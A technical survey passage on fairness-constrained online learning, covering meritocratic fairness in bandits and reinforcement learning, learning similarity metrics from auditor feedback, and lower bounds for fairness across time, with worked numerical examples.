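The new algorithm can also choose several candidates per round. It accepts whole chains from the top down while there is room, then fills the remaining places by lottery from the first chain that is too large to fit. If the number of loans is unlimited, it lends to everyone in a chain that reaches above zero, so with high probability it refuses nobody whose expected payoff is positive. This removes the artificial competition between classes that the group had criticised in its first model.

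Joseph and colleagues also consider infinitely many options. In each round, the learner may choose any point of a shape such as a square, and the payoff is linear in the coordinates, so the best point is a corner. Their algorithm chooses points uniformly at random from the whole shape until the best corner's confidence interval no longer overlaps the second-best corner's, and then picks the best corner. If the best corner beats the second-best by Δ, regret is of order log T / Δ². They prove that on a square, every fair algorithm can have regret of order at least 1/Δ. Because Δ can be arbitrarily small, no fair algorithm has a single sublinear regret bound that holds for every linear payoff function on the square, although algorithms without the fairness constraint do.

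Regret is even worse on a circle. A circle has no corners, and every point has neighbours too close to distinguish with any finite amount of data. Chaining then connects all the points, so a fair learner must choose uniformly forever. If the coefficient vector has length 1, the best point has an expected reward of 1 and the average point has 0, so the learner loses an average of 1 per round and its regret is linear.

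### When decisions change what comes next

In the settings so far, today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's candidates. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) allow it to, as when a firm's hiring changes its workforce and the pool of people who apply later. They define the merit of an action as its long-term reward, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards, and keep the rest of the rule.

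Their hard example is a row of n states with two actions. One action moves the learner a step to the right, and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give either 0.5 or 1. Until the learner has seen the last state, the two actions may be equally good, so fairness requires it to choose each with equal probability. With 30 states, it must move right 29 times in a row, which takes about a billion steps on average. An unfair learner can get there in 29 steps. With k actions, fair learning takes at least on the order of k^n steps.

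Allowing the learner to favour an action that is worse by at most a small amount helps much more than allowing the probabilities to differ slightly. Jabbari and colleagues then give an algorithm whose learning time is polynomial in everything except 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one, and show that an exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is unavoidable. They left open whether a rule could also compare decisions made at different times without a large loss.

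### 2026: fairness for every context at once

Zhang and Wang return to decisions without lasting effects, but the profile now describes the person being served instead of the candidates. In their example, a video platform chooses one of K creators for each arriving viewer and shows a clip by that creator. The context x describes the viewer, and a creator's merit for that viewer is the expected payoff f_k(x), such as watch time.

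Their rule is stricter than the 2016 version, which covers only contexts that occur. With probability at least 1 − δ, the platform must never give a creator a higher chance than an equal or better creator, in any round and for any possible viewer, including types that have not yet arrived. They argue that a weaker rule could hide unfair treatment in rare contexts.

They make up for this with stronger assumptions about the problem:

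- **Random contexts.** Each context comes independently from one fixed distribution, which has a density on a bounded set. Each payoff is a linear function of the context plus noise.
- **Few near-ties.** For any two options, the probability that their payoffs differ by more than zero but at most ρ is itself at most a constant times ρ.
- **Each option clearly best somewhere.** Every option beats all others by a fixed margin h on some fixed share of contexts, and contexts in that region vary enough to estimate the option's payoff function.

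The last assumption matters because after the learner stops experimenting, it still chooses each option for some viewers, and so keeps learning about all the options.

The algorithm needs to know T and h, and works in two stages. It first chooses at random for a number of rounds of order log T and makes a rough estimate of each payoff function. After that, for each new context, it does the following:

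1. Chain together options whose rough estimates differ by at most h/2, and keep the chain at the top. If it contains only one option, choose it.
2. Otherwise, re-estimate the payoffs using all the data so far, and chain the remaining options again with a tolerance of order √(log T / t), where t is the current round.
3. Choose uniformly from the top chain.

In round t, an option in the top chain can be worse than the best by at most K times the tolerance. By the near-tie assumption, the probability of drawing a context on which the algorithm loses anything is of the same order. The expected loss in round t is the product of the two, which is of order log T / t. Since the sum of 1/t up to T is about log T, the total regret is of order log² T, whereas an ordinary learner would achieve log T.

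### The zone of unresolved comparisons

Zhang and Wang prove that every algorithm with δ of order 1/T incurs this extra factor. Their example has two options and a context x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The average reward is x for option 1 and an unknown constant θ between −1/2 and 1/2 for option 2. The best rule is to choose option 1 whenever x is above θ, so the algorithm only has to learn θ.

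After t rounds, a good estimate of θ is off by about 1/√t. A learner without the fairness rule acts on its estimate and makes a mistake only when x falls between the estimate and θ. The probability of this is of order 1/√t, and each mistake loses at most about 1/√t, so the expected loss in round t is of order 1/t and the total over T rounds is of order log T.

A fair learner cannot always act on its best guess. Zhang and Wang find a band of contexts near the estimate, with a width of order √(log T / t), where each option still has a probability of at least √δ, given the data, of being the better one. They call this band the "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone". The rule allows a mistaken preference with probability at most δ, which is much smaller than √δ, so the learner can favour an option on only a tiny part of the zone and must toss a coin on the rest.

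With T = 1,000,000 and t = 10,000, the estimate is off by about 0.01, while √(log T / t) is about 0.037. Both the chance of landing in the zone and the loss there are larger by a factor of order √(log T), so the expected loss per round grows by a factor of log T. For this T, log T is 13.8 and log² T is 191. In the proof, the extra factor is log(1/δ), which is about log T because Zhang and Wang allow only about a 1/T probability of any unfairness.

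### Why both the exponential gap and the single logarithm hold

| Problem | Contexts | Regret without fairness | Regret with fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of d features | any sequence | at most k²d | at least of order 2^d |
| Linear payoffs, up to k candidates per round | any sequence | at most of order d√T | at most of order dk√T |
| Linear payoffs, fixed options, few near-ties | random | of order log T | of order log² T |

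The table leaves out logarithms in the second row. In the conjunction problem, the adversary never repeats a profile and orders them so that each outcome gives almost no information about the next. A linear function, by contrast, has only a few unknown coefficients, so each observation of an option improves that option's estimate for every context. Random contexts also prevent an adversary from repeatedly choosing cases in the zone of unresolved comparisons, and a random case becomes less likely to fall in that zone as it shrinks. If an adversary can keep presenting near-ties, even an unconstrained learner has regret of order √T in the worst case.

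The exponential gap describes growth in the number of features d, while Zhang and Wang hold the number of features and options fixed and describe growth in T. The constants in front of log² T can therefore be large.

### Smooth payoffs and three or more options

Payoffs need not be linear in the context. Zhang and Wang also treat payoff functions that are merely smooth, for which the learner must estimate each option's payoff separately in each neighbourhood of the context space. Up to logarithms, their fair algorithm has regret of order

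T^((β + d − αβ) / (2β + d)),

where d is the number of features, β > 1 measures how smooth the functions are, and α ≤ 1 measures how rare near-ties are. This is also the best possible rate without fairness when αβ ≤ d, so the fairness rule adds at most logarithmic factors there. For larger αβ, the best rate remains an open question. With β = 2 and α = 1, a million decisions give a value of 100 for two features and about 19,000 for ten, leaving out constants.

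An existing algorithm by Hu, Kallus and Mao was designed without the fairness rule, but with two options it is already fair, because ruling out one option in a neighbourhood settles the ranking there. With three or more, the learner still has to rank the rejected option against the others, which is hard when it learns locally. Its estimate of an option's payoff in one neighbourhood depends on how often it chose that option nearby. If it stops choosing the option on one side of a border, it may have too little data for an accurate estimate on the other side, and a later comparison there can go wrong.

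Zhang and Wang's algorithm drops an option from a neighbourhood only when the option falls out of the top chain. They also need to assume that, outside the region where an option is best, its shortfall grows at some minimum rate with distance from the region's edge. The places where an option has not been dropped then have a regular enough shape for reliable estimates.

Zhang and Wang tested the algorithms in simulations with 5,000 decisions, repeated ten times. With ten options and linear payoffs, their fair algorithm had regret on the same scale as three standard learning algorithms and made far fewer unfair decisions. Results were similar with four options and smooth payoffs, and in a test where a broker assigns real wines to three agents, with profits computed from the wines' quality scores. The tests measured unfairness only for contexts that occurred, although the theorem covers all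 of them. They also provide little evidence about the log² T guarantee, because the constants in the proof imply an opening phase of at least 340,000 random decisions for ten options at this horizon, so the simulated algorithm must have used a much shorter one.

Zhang and Wang also prove that someone who slightly corrupts the observed rewards can make their algorithm for smooth payoffs persistently unfair without changing the order of its regret.

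## 2018 to 2024: similar treatment when similarity itself must be learned

Merit-based fairness compares people only by their expected payoff, so it cannot express an idea of fairness that conflicts with payoff. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a college that wants to favour applicants from a disadvantaged group, even if it expects them to perform worse once admitted. A college might also want a metric that ignores attributes people cannot change, such as race, age and gender.

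Gillen and colleagues return to the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues because it keeps the similarity metric separate from payoff, but they don't assume that anyone can write the metric down. In their model, a regulator looks at the learner's decisions and points out which pairs of people it treated too differently, without saying by how much. The learner has to work out the metric from these objections while it is also learning which decisions pay.

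### The best fair choice in a single round

As in the linear setting of Joseph and colleagues, k candidates arrive in each round, and one unknown linear function of d features gives the expected payoff r_i of each candidate i. The learner draws one candidate, choosing candidate i with probability p_i. Let D_ij be the distance between candidates i and j. A learner that knew all payoffs and distances would solve this linear program:

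maximise p_1 · r_1 + … + p_k · r_k

subject to |p_i − p_j| ≤ D_ij for every pair, p_i ≥ 0, and p_1 + … + p_k ≤ 1.

Suppose two candidates have expected payoffs of 0.8 and 0.5, and the distance between them is 0.2. The best fair probabilities of choosing them are 0.6 and 0.4, which earn 0.68 on average. Always choosing the first candidate would earn 0.8, so the fair benchmark is lower than the unconstrained one.

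Gillen and colleagues measure regret against the fair benchmark. Regret in each round is the expected payoff of the program's solution minus the expected payoff of the learner's own probabilities. In the example, a learner that gives both candidates equal chances earns 0.65 and has a regret of 0.03. A learner that always chooses the first has a regret of −0.12, because it earns more than any fair learner could. Low regret can therefore be a sign of unfairness, so Gillen and colleagues count violations separately.

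### Estimating payoffs and distances together

The learner must estimate both payoffs and distances. It estimates payoffs by regression and adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, much as UCB does. To estimate distances, it needs an assumption about the metric, and Gillen and colleagues assume a Mahalanobis distance. Under this assumption, an unknown matrix A stretches, shrinks or mixes the features, and D_ij is the straight-line distance between the transformed profiles. The square of this distance is a weighted sum of products of feature differences, so learning the metric means learning d² weights.

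For this they use a method by Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, which predicts the value of a linear function and finds out only whether each prediction was too high. With m unknown weights, it makes at most order m · log(m/ε) predictions that are wrong by more than ε. The learner runs one copy, which Gillen and colleagues call a distance estimator, for each pair of positions in the list of candidates. A round then goes as follows:

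1. Compute an optimistic payoff for each candidate and a guessed distance for each pair.
2. Solve the linear program with these numbers, draw a candidate, and observe the payoff.
3. For every pair the regulator objects to, tell that pair's estimator that its guess was too high.
4. For every other pair whose probabilities differ by exactly the guessed distance, tell the estimator that its guess was not too high.
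5. Reset the remaining estimators to their state before the round.

Step 5 is necessary because the regulator judges the probabilities and never sees the guesses. If the guessed distance is 0.3 but the two probabilities differ by only 0.1, the absence of an objection shows only that the true distance is at least 0.1. The learner does not need to learn anything in this case, because a guess that did not limit the probabilities did not reduce the payoff. Gillen and colleagues prove that if every guess that did limit the probabilities is within ε of the true distance, the errors reduce the payoff by at most k³ε in that round.

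The learner uses optimistic estimates of payoffs but not of distances. Always assuming the largest distances still possible would give the highest payoff, but each objection might then rule out only a small fraction of the possible metrics. A guess nearer the middle of the possible metrics rules out a large share of them whenever it is wrong.

### What the learner gains from a limited number of violations

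With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of this algorithm is at most of order

k²d² · log(d · ‖AᵀA‖ / ε) + k³εT + d√T · log(T/δ),

where ‖AᵀA‖ measures the overall size of the metric's weights. The first term covers the rounds in which a guess that mattered was wrong by more than ε, the second covers the small errors in all other rounds, and the third is the usual price of learning a linear payoff function. The number of pairs whose probabilities differ by more than D_ij + ε is always at most of order

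k²d² · log(d · ‖AᵀA‖ / ε).

With ε = 1/(k³T), the second term of the regret is at most a constant. Regret then grows like √T, up to logarithms, and the number of violations grows only like log T. For two candidates, five features, a million rounds and ‖AᵀA‖ = 1, the formula gives about 1,750 violations, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.01, it gives about 620, but the regret bound then includes a term of 80,000. The count excludes violations smaller than ε, which may occur in every round.

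A learner that must never break an unknown rule is in a much worse position. When it gives all candidates equal chances, it gets no objections and learns nothing about the metric. To find out whether a difference in chances is acceptable, it has to try one, and the first attempt may break the rule. If it avoids this risk by always tossing a coin between the two candidates in the example, it loses 0.03 per round, or 30,000 over a million rounds.

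Gillen and colleagues also consider the case where a bank can lend to any number of applicants. The linear program then requires only that each probability be at most 1. The bound on violations stays the same, and the main term of the regret rises from order d√T to order dk²√T.

### An auditor who reports one pair

The regulator in this model must find every violation in every round and judge consistently by a Mahalanobis distance. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020) drop both requirements in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*. Their auditor reports a single violating pair if one exists, and may judge similarity by any non-negative symmetric function, which need not satisfy the triangle inequality and may change from one round to the next.

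Their learner also solves a different problem, in which it predicts in each round whether each of k people will, for example, repay a loan, and then sees the true answer for all of them. It uses a random mixture of classifiers from a finite collection H, so each person has some probability of a positive prediction. Regret is its expected number of errors minus that of the best fixed mixture whose probabilities differ by at most D + α for every two people in the same round. The tolerance α is a small constant, and the auditor objects only when a difference exceeds D + α + ε.

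Bechavod and colleagues turn each objection into training data. If the auditor reports that Ann's probability was too high compared with Bob's, the learner adds C artificial records in which Ann defaulted and C in which Bob repaid. It then passes these and the real records to an ordinary learning algorithm with no fairness constraint. The expected number of errors on the artificial records is C plus C times the difference between Ann's and Bob's probabilities, so the algorithm reduces its errors by bringing the two probabilities closer together.

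The number of copies must be large enough that unfairness never pays. In a round with a violation, the learner may make up to k fewer real errors than the benchmark, but it also incurs a penalty at least Cε larger. If C is at least (k + 1)/ε, the round adds at least 1 to the combined regret for errors and penalties. A bound on the combined regret then seems to limit the number of violations as well. With a standard method that gives each classifier a weight, the bound for both regret and violations is

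(C + k) · √(T · ln|H|).

For ten people per round, ε = 0.1 and a thousand classifiers, C is 110 and the bound is about 315,000 after a million rounds. This is weak, at about 32% of all rounds, but the share falls to about 3% after a hundred million rounds.

In a later version, Bechavod and colleagues acknowledge an error in their original proof of the bound on violations. The learner can change its rule every round, while the benchmark keeps one rule throughout. The learner may therefore make fewer errors than the benchmark even in rounds without violations, and this advantage can offset the penalties from the other rounds. They now assume that the learner has no such advantage. They argue that any advantage should be small if the auditor's judgements fit the prediction task well, or if the people in different rounds resemble each other, but do not prove this in general.

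### Outcomes only for the people accepted

*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) extends the auditor model to lenders that see outcomes only for the loans they grant. The lender learns less from a refusal than it would in an ordinary bandit problem, because it does not see whether the refusal was a mistake. It learns more from an acceptance, because repayment or default also shows whether a refusal would have been correct.

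They translate the problem into a known one called a contextual combinatorial semi-bandit, in which the learner selects several people per round and sees a separate result for each person selected. The translation replaces the true errors with losses that the lender can always compute:

| Applicant | True error if accepted | True error if refused | New loss if accepted | New loss if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
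| Would repay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Would default | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A refusal always has a loss of 1/2, so the lender does not need to know what a refused applicant would have done. For each applicant, the difference in loss between accepting and refusing is exactly half the difference in true error, so regret measured in the new losses is half the regret in true errors. The artificial records for reported pairs enter the problem in the same way, with labels the learner already knows.

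Bechavod and Roth also close the gap in the violation bound by letting the penalty weight C grow with the horizon. The learner can beat the benchmark by at most k errors per round, or kT in total. Each violation adds at least Cε to the combined regret, so this advantage can offset at most kT/(Cε) violations. A larger C lowers that number but raises the bound on the combined regret, which is of order C^(3/2) · √T. With C = T^(1/5), both quantities grow like T^(4/5), which is the rate for regret and for the number of rounds with a violation. The benchmark is the most accurate fixed mixture that no panel would object to in any round, at a tolerance slightly stricter than the one used to count violations.

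The algorithm behind this rate keeps a weight for every classifier in H, which is impractical when H is large. Bechavod and Roth give a second algorithm that repeatedly solves ordinary classification problems on randomly altered data. Its rate is T^(41/45) for both quantities. Ignoring constants, that is about 293,000 for a million rounds, compared with 63,000 for the first algorithm. The second algorithm also needs a small set of test cases on which any two classifiers in H disagree at least once. Researchers know such sets for conjunctions and some other simple classes.

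This second algorithm produces one classifier at a time. Suppose one classifier accepts only Ann, another accepts only Bob, and the learner uses each half the time. Ann and Bob have equal chances of acceptance, but an auditor who saw only the classifier in use would always object. The learner must therefore draw many classifiers per round and show the auditors the resulting acceptance probabilities.

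### Panels of auditors

One auditor may be biased, so Bechavod and Roth let a panel decide. A violation counts if at least a fraction γ of the members object. If γ is 1, every member must object, and if γ is small enough, one objection is enough. For any given pair of people, the panel decides exactly as one of its members would, though that member can differ from pair to pair. Suppose five auditors put the distance between Ann and Bob at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three objections are needed. The two stricter auditors object whenever the third does, and the two more lenient ones object only if the third does, so the panel's decision always matches the third auditor's.

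*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) shows that the same holds for any monotone voting rule, meaning any rule under which an additional objection never cancels a reported violation. For example, a panel might report a pair if its chair objects or if four of its five members do. The panel and the voting rule may change every round. A member without a veto has to list every pair they object to, because if each member named only one, the panel could miss a pair that enough of them objected to.

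Bechavod's 2024 algorithm also changes how the learner weighs errors against unfairness. A fixed weight may be too low, so that the learner ignores strict auditors, or higher than lenient auditors require, which worsens the regret bound. The algorithm instead raises the weight after objections and otherwise lowers it gradually. In the basic version, when the learner sees all outcomes, regret is of order √T and the number of rounds with a violation is of order T^(3/4). When it sees outcomes only for people it accepts, the rates are T^(2/3) and T^(5/6). Regret is measured against the best fixed mixture that treats no pair more differently than the deciding auditor's distance allows, but a violation is counted only if the difference in treatment exceeds that distance by more than α.

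A learner can also choose a different balance between regret and fairness violations. With all outcomes visible, it can have regret of order T^(1/2 + 2b) and violations of order T^(3/4 − b), for any b between 0 and 1/4. With one-sided feedback, the rates are T^(2/3 + 2b) and T^(5/6 − b), for b between 0 and 1/6. The table gives these values for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Outcomes seen | Balance | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
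|---|---|---|---|
| All | lowest regret (b = 0) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| All | equal rates (b = 1/12) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All | fewest violations (b = 1/4) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Only for people accepted | lowest regret (b = 0) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Only for people accepted | equal rates (b = 1/18) | 46,400 | 46,400 |
| Only for people accepted | fewest violations (b = 1/6) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

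At either end of the range, lowering the exponent of violations further raises the exponent of regret by twice as much. The last balance in each group is pointless in theory because its regret is linear, and a learner that gives everyone the same probability also has linear regret but never commits a violation. Bechavod leaves open how many violations are unavoidable for a learner with sublinear regret, so better balances may exist.

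The algorithm is faster than its predecessors, which by Bechavod's count could need as many calls to a classification solver per round as there are rounds in total. With ten people per round, a tolerance of 0.1 and a million rounds, it needs about 127,000 calls per round when it receives all outcomes, which is still a lot for a lender that decides on ten loans at a time.

### Similar people who arrive in different rounds

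These guarantees compare only people who are present in the same round. If one person arrives at a time, there are no pairs to report, so the fairness condition has no effect. In the example with two utility models, a learner under any of these guarantees could reverse its decision after the first person without violating the condition.

Even the fair benchmark of Gillen and colleagues treats the same person differently from day to day, because its linear program sets each candidate's selection probability based on who else is present. The candidate with an expected payoff of 0.8 is selected with probability 0.6 next to a rival at distance 0.2, but with probability 1 next to an equally weak rival at distance 1. The later work on auditors uses a single fixed rule as its benchmark, but the learner's own rule can still change in every round.

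Bechavod and colleagues prove that, if everyone comes independently from one fixed distribution, the average of all the rules the learner used treats all but a small share of pairs from the population about as similarly as the auditor demands, even if the two people never arrive together. Both the share of exceptions and the extra tolerance shrink like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 after a million rounds. A lender could adopt the average rule once it has finished learning, but the guarantee does not cover differences in treatment between people who arrived early and late in the learning period. Xue and colleagues later impose a similarity rule on a whole population.

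Gillen and colleagues left out comparisons between rounds so that the learner could improve without being bound by decisions it made before it knew anything about the metric. They also point out that if the fairness condition applied across rounds, no learner could guarantee both sublinear regret and a sublinear number of violations.

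## 2018: one fixed treatment for each type of person forces linear regret

Gillen and colleagues mention this limit only in a remark, saying that examples are easy to construct. Two other papers from the same year examine fairness between people who arrive at different times. *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making* (Heidari and Krause, 2018) requires similar treatment only for people who arrive close together, because a permanent requirement would make learning impossible. The first version of Gupta and Kamble's paper uses the permanent requirement as a baseline and proves that it forces linear regret in all but trivial cases.

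### A finite list of possible utility models

In the model of Gupta and Kamble, one person arrives in each of T rounds. Each person's context is one of C types, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner chooses a decision x between 0 and 1, and a higher x is better for every type of person. Where people prefer lower numbers, as with prices or prison sentences, x can stand for 1 minus the original decision. After each decision, the learner receives a random payoff that follows the unknown utility model.

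The model rests on three further assumptions:

- The learner has a finite list of utility models and knows that one of them is true.
- For each type and decision, the payoff can take only finitely many values. If the decision lies strictly between 0 and 1, each of these values has a positive probability under every model, so no single outcome can rule a model out.
- The mean payoff is continuous and concave in x, meaning that each further increase in x adds no more than the previous equal increase did. Its absolute value never exceeds a number B.

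### Fairness between any two rounds

Let c_t and x_t be the context and the decision in round t. A learner satisfies fairness-across-time if

|x_t − x_s| ≤ K · d(c_t, c_s) for all rounds t and s.

This is the Lipschitz condition, now applied to every pair of decisions the learner actually takes, however far apart in time. A bank that lends a large amount to one applicant and a small amount to a similar one breaks the rule, whichever applicant came first.

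People of the same type are at distance zero, so the first decision for a type fixes the decision for every later person of that type. It also restricts the decisions for other types. Suppose K = 0.5 and the first applicant receives a loan of 0.5. Applicants of another type at distance 0.4 must then receive between 0.3 and 0.7 from then on.

*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) uses salaries to illustrate how strict such a rule is. If women's average pay in 2022 must be at least as high as men's in 2020, and men's in 2020 at least as high as women's in 2022, then average pay for the role can never change.

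### The rule costs almost nothing when the learner knows the utility model

Let U_K be the average utility per round of the best fixed rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A learner that knows the utility model can repeat this rule in every round, which satisfies fairness-across-time and earns T · U_K on average. Gupta and Kamble prove that no policy that satisfies fairness-across-time can earn much more:

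T · U_K ≤ best achievable total ≤ T · U_K + 2BC.

A policy can earn slightly more than the best fixed rule because the fairness constraint restricts only decisions the learner actually takes, and some types may not have arrived yet. In the earlier loan example with one losing and one profitable type, a bank that will see only one applicant can lend nothing to the losing type and earn 1.10 on average, against 1.058 under the best fixed rule. This advantage disappears with two or more applicants, because a bank whose first applicant is of the losing type does best by lending 0.5 anyway, so that it can lend the full amount to the profitable applicants likely to follow. The gain in this example is therefore at most 0.042, while the bound 2BC allows a gain of up to 4.8.

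The proof compares the policy with a cautious rule that, in each round, gives each type the lowest decision the learner's past decisions still allow. By the triangle inequality for the metric, this rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so it earns at most U_K per round on average. The policy can differ from the cautious rule only when a type first appears, because afterwards that type's decision is fixed and the two agree. Each first appearance can gain the policy at most 2B over the rule, so the total gain across all C types is at most 2BC.

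Gupta and Kamble measure regret against T · U_K, which is a sensible fair benchmark because the gain is at most a constant. Any regret that grows with T must therefore come from not knowing the utility model.

### Regret in the two-model example

In the earlier example with a single type, the mean utility of decision x is x under model A and −x under model B. Under fairness-across-time, the learner chooses x for the first person and must repeat it for everyone else. If A is true, the benchmark earns T and the learner earns xT, so regret is (1 − x)T. If B is true, the benchmark earns 0 and the learner loses xT, so regret is xT. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

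| First decision | Regret under A after a million rounds | Regret under B after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 750,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Without a fairness rule, regret in this example is at most 1. With a first decision of 0.5, the learner has evidence of about a million to one for the true model after roughly 25 people. It still loses 0.5 on each of the remaining 999,975 people because the fairness rule doesn't let it change its decision.

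Choosing the first decision at random doesn't help. Regret is linear in x, so a random first decision has the same expected regret as choosing its average value. Prior knowledge reduces expected regret only in proportion to the chance that the learner is wrong. A learner that is 90% sure of model A does best by starting with x = 1, and its expected regret is then T/10, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

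The example also shows why Gillen and colleagues say that a learner could not avoid linear regret by breaking the rule occasionally. Any first decision is at least 0.5 away from the best decision under one of the two models. If that model is true, sublinear regret requires nearly all later decisions to be close to the best one. Those decisions differ from the first and so break the rule, which makes the number of violations grow in proportion to T.

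### The general lower bound

Gupta and Kamble call the result "a fairly straightforward observation" that is still worth formalising. Suppose the list contains two utility models, each with a unique best fixed Lipschitz rule, and these rules differ. Then, for every long enough horizon T, every learner that satisfies fairness-across-time has regret of at least κT under at least one model on the list. The constant κ > 0 depends on the problem, but not on T or the learner.

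The proof has five steps:

1. Choose a type c′ for which the two best rules prescribe different decisions. Let p be the probability that the first person is of this type.
2. When that happens, the learner has no outcomes yet, so its decision x for this person cannot depend on which model is true.
3. Now help the learner by revealing the true model immediately after this decision. This can only lower its regret.
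4. The learner must still give x to everyone of type c′. Let g_A(x) be the average loss per round, if A is true, of the best fixed rule that gives x to type c′, compared with the best Lipschitz rule of all. Define g_B(x) in the same way. The two losses cannot both be zero, because x would then be the best decision for c′ under both models, which contradicts step 1. So for every x, the larger of the two is positive. It changes continuously with x, so over the interval from 0 to 1 it has a smallest value g, which is also positive.
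5. Even a learner that knows the model can gain only a constant by exploiting types that have not yet arrived. Its regret under one of the models is therefore at least p · (gT − 2B(C + 1)), which is more than half of pgT once T exceeds 4B(C + 1)/g.

In the two-model example, p is 1 and the smallest value of the larger loss is 1/2, which agrees with the direct calculation.

Step 3 shows that the result holds even with full feedback. A bank would still have linear regret if it could see how every refused loan would have turned out, or if it received a complete description of the utility model after its first decision, because it has to make that first decision without evidence.

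But the constant κ can be very small. Suppose that type c′ makes up 1% of applicants, that its decision does not restrict the decisions for other types, and that A and B differ only in the mean utility for c′, which is x or −x as before. Then p is 0.01 and g is 0.005, so the proof guarantees a regret of at least about 50 over a million rounds. If the outcomes of other applicants carry no information about the model, the actual regret is about 5,000, because the learner knows nothing about c′ when it first decides on that type, no matter when that happens. If they do carry information, the learner sees 99 other applicants on average before the first one of type c′, and by then it can often tell which model is true. Regret is greatest for common types, which arrive before the learner has seen much.

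### Which assumptions the result needs

The uniqueness assumption ensures that no single decision for c′ is best under both models. This excludes trivial cases in which learning has no value for the decision. For example, suppose a bank earns 10% interest and knows that an applicant type defaults with a probability of either 2% or 5%, whatever the size of the loan. Both are below the break-even rate of about 9.1%, so lending the full amount is best in either case. The bank can do that from the first applicant and have no regret, even if it never learns which figure is right.

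If the default rate is either 5% or 15%, the bank earns 0.045 per unit lent at the lower rate and loses 0.065 at the higher one. The best decision is therefore 1, the largest loan, at 5% and 0, no loan, at 15%. The first loan with the smallest worst-case regret is about 0.41, which gives a regret of roughly 0.027 per applicant at either rate. Over a million applicants, the total regret is about 26,600 times the largest loan.

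Ties can also let the learner avoid linear regret. If one model puts the default rate exactly at break-even, every loan size is equally good under that model, so the bank can choose the size that is best under the other. Gupta and Kamble point out that a small random change to the mean utilities removes such ties, so they are rare.

The proof of the lower bound uses only two models, so the learner's worst case is at least as bad with any longer or infinite list that includes them. Assuming a finite list matters more for proving that some algorithm does well.

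The finite number of types ensures that the first person has a positive probability of being of type c′ and keeps the constant 2B(C + 1) finite. The first decision would still constrain later ones without this assumption. If the context included exact income, two applicants might never be identical, but everyone close to the first applicant would still have to receive nearly the same decision. With K fixed, the learner would keep incurring regret on all these similar applicants.

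### Letting the rule relax as time passes

Gupta and Kamble define fairness-across-time more generally by replacing K with a function K(s) of the number of rounds s between two decisions. If K(s) increases with s, a decision restricts later ones less and less. For example, if K(s) = 0.001 · s, two types at distance 1 may receive completely different decisions 1,000 rounds apart.

This helps only between people of different types. The distance between two people of the same type is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any K(s). The first decision for each type is therefore still permanent, and the regret in the two-model example is unchanged.

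The rule could allow different decisions for people of the same type only if it counted the time between those decisions as a difference between the people. For example, it might let any two decisions differ by 0.001 for each round between them. In the two-model example, a learner could then start at 0.5, identify the model within about 25 rounds, and move towards the best decision by 0.001 per round. It would reach that decision after another 500 rounds, with a total regret of about 140 regardless of the horizon.

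Gupta and Kamble reject this solution because they do not consider time a valid reason for treating similar people differently. It would let a bank treat someone from one group favourably and later treat a similar person from another group unfavourably, with only the date as justification.

A rule could also permit a limited number of changes. Research on ordinary bandits shows what such a limit costs without any fairness motive. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* gives the best possible regret for a learner that may change options at most S times, when an adversary fixes all payoffs in advance. With n options, *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) puts it at

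min( T · √(n/S), T ),

up to logarithmic factors. For any fixed S, this is linear in T. With two options and 100 permitted changes, the loss is about 0.14 per round, ignoring constants. If each option instead has a fixed payoff distribution, the best rate improves in steps as the limit rises, according to *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019). In the two-model example, a single change is enough to reduce regret from at least T/2 to at most 1, since the learner can try x = 1 once and then keep or drop it.

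### Comparing only people who arrive close together

Heidari and Krause limit the comparison to a window of time. They are motivated by United States employment law, where people who allege unequal treatment usually point to someone in a similar position whom the employer treated better. For example, an employer might reject an applicant and then keep looking for people with the same qualifications.

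Their learner predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each person, such as a suitable salary on a standard scale, and sees the correct number afterwards. Any two predictions y_t and y_s no more than W rounds apart must satisfy

|y_t − y_s| ≤ d(c_t, c_s) + γ,

where the slack γ is a small positive number. Heidari and Krause show with an example that the window W has to be finite. Everyone is of the same type, and the correct prediction is either always 0 or always 1. Any learner gets the first prediction wrong with probability at least one half. It then knows the right answer, but with an infinite window it must stay within γ of its first prediction, so its error is at least 1 − γ for ever.

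The slack γ matters as much as the window W. With γ = 0 and only one type of person, each prediction would have to equal the one before it, even if W were 1. With positive slack, the learner can change its prediction by γ, wait until its older predictions drop out of the window, and change it again.

Their algorithm works on top of any standard learning method:

1. Use the data so far to compute the prediction the standard method would make for the new person.
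2. For each of the last W people, compute the range of predictions that the rule allows, and take the part that all these ranges share. The triangle inequality guarantees that it is never empty and always has a length of at least γ.
3. If the standard prediction lies in this shared range, use it. Otherwise, use the nearest end of the range.

If the standard method needs N observations to reach a given accuracy, the fair version needs at most N + W/γ before it can permanently follow an equally accurate rule. Heidari and Krause show that in some cases it cannot be faster. With a window of W = 1,000 people and a slack of γ = 0.05, the delay is up to 20,000 people. The theorem assumes that every rule the learner might settle on is itself fair.

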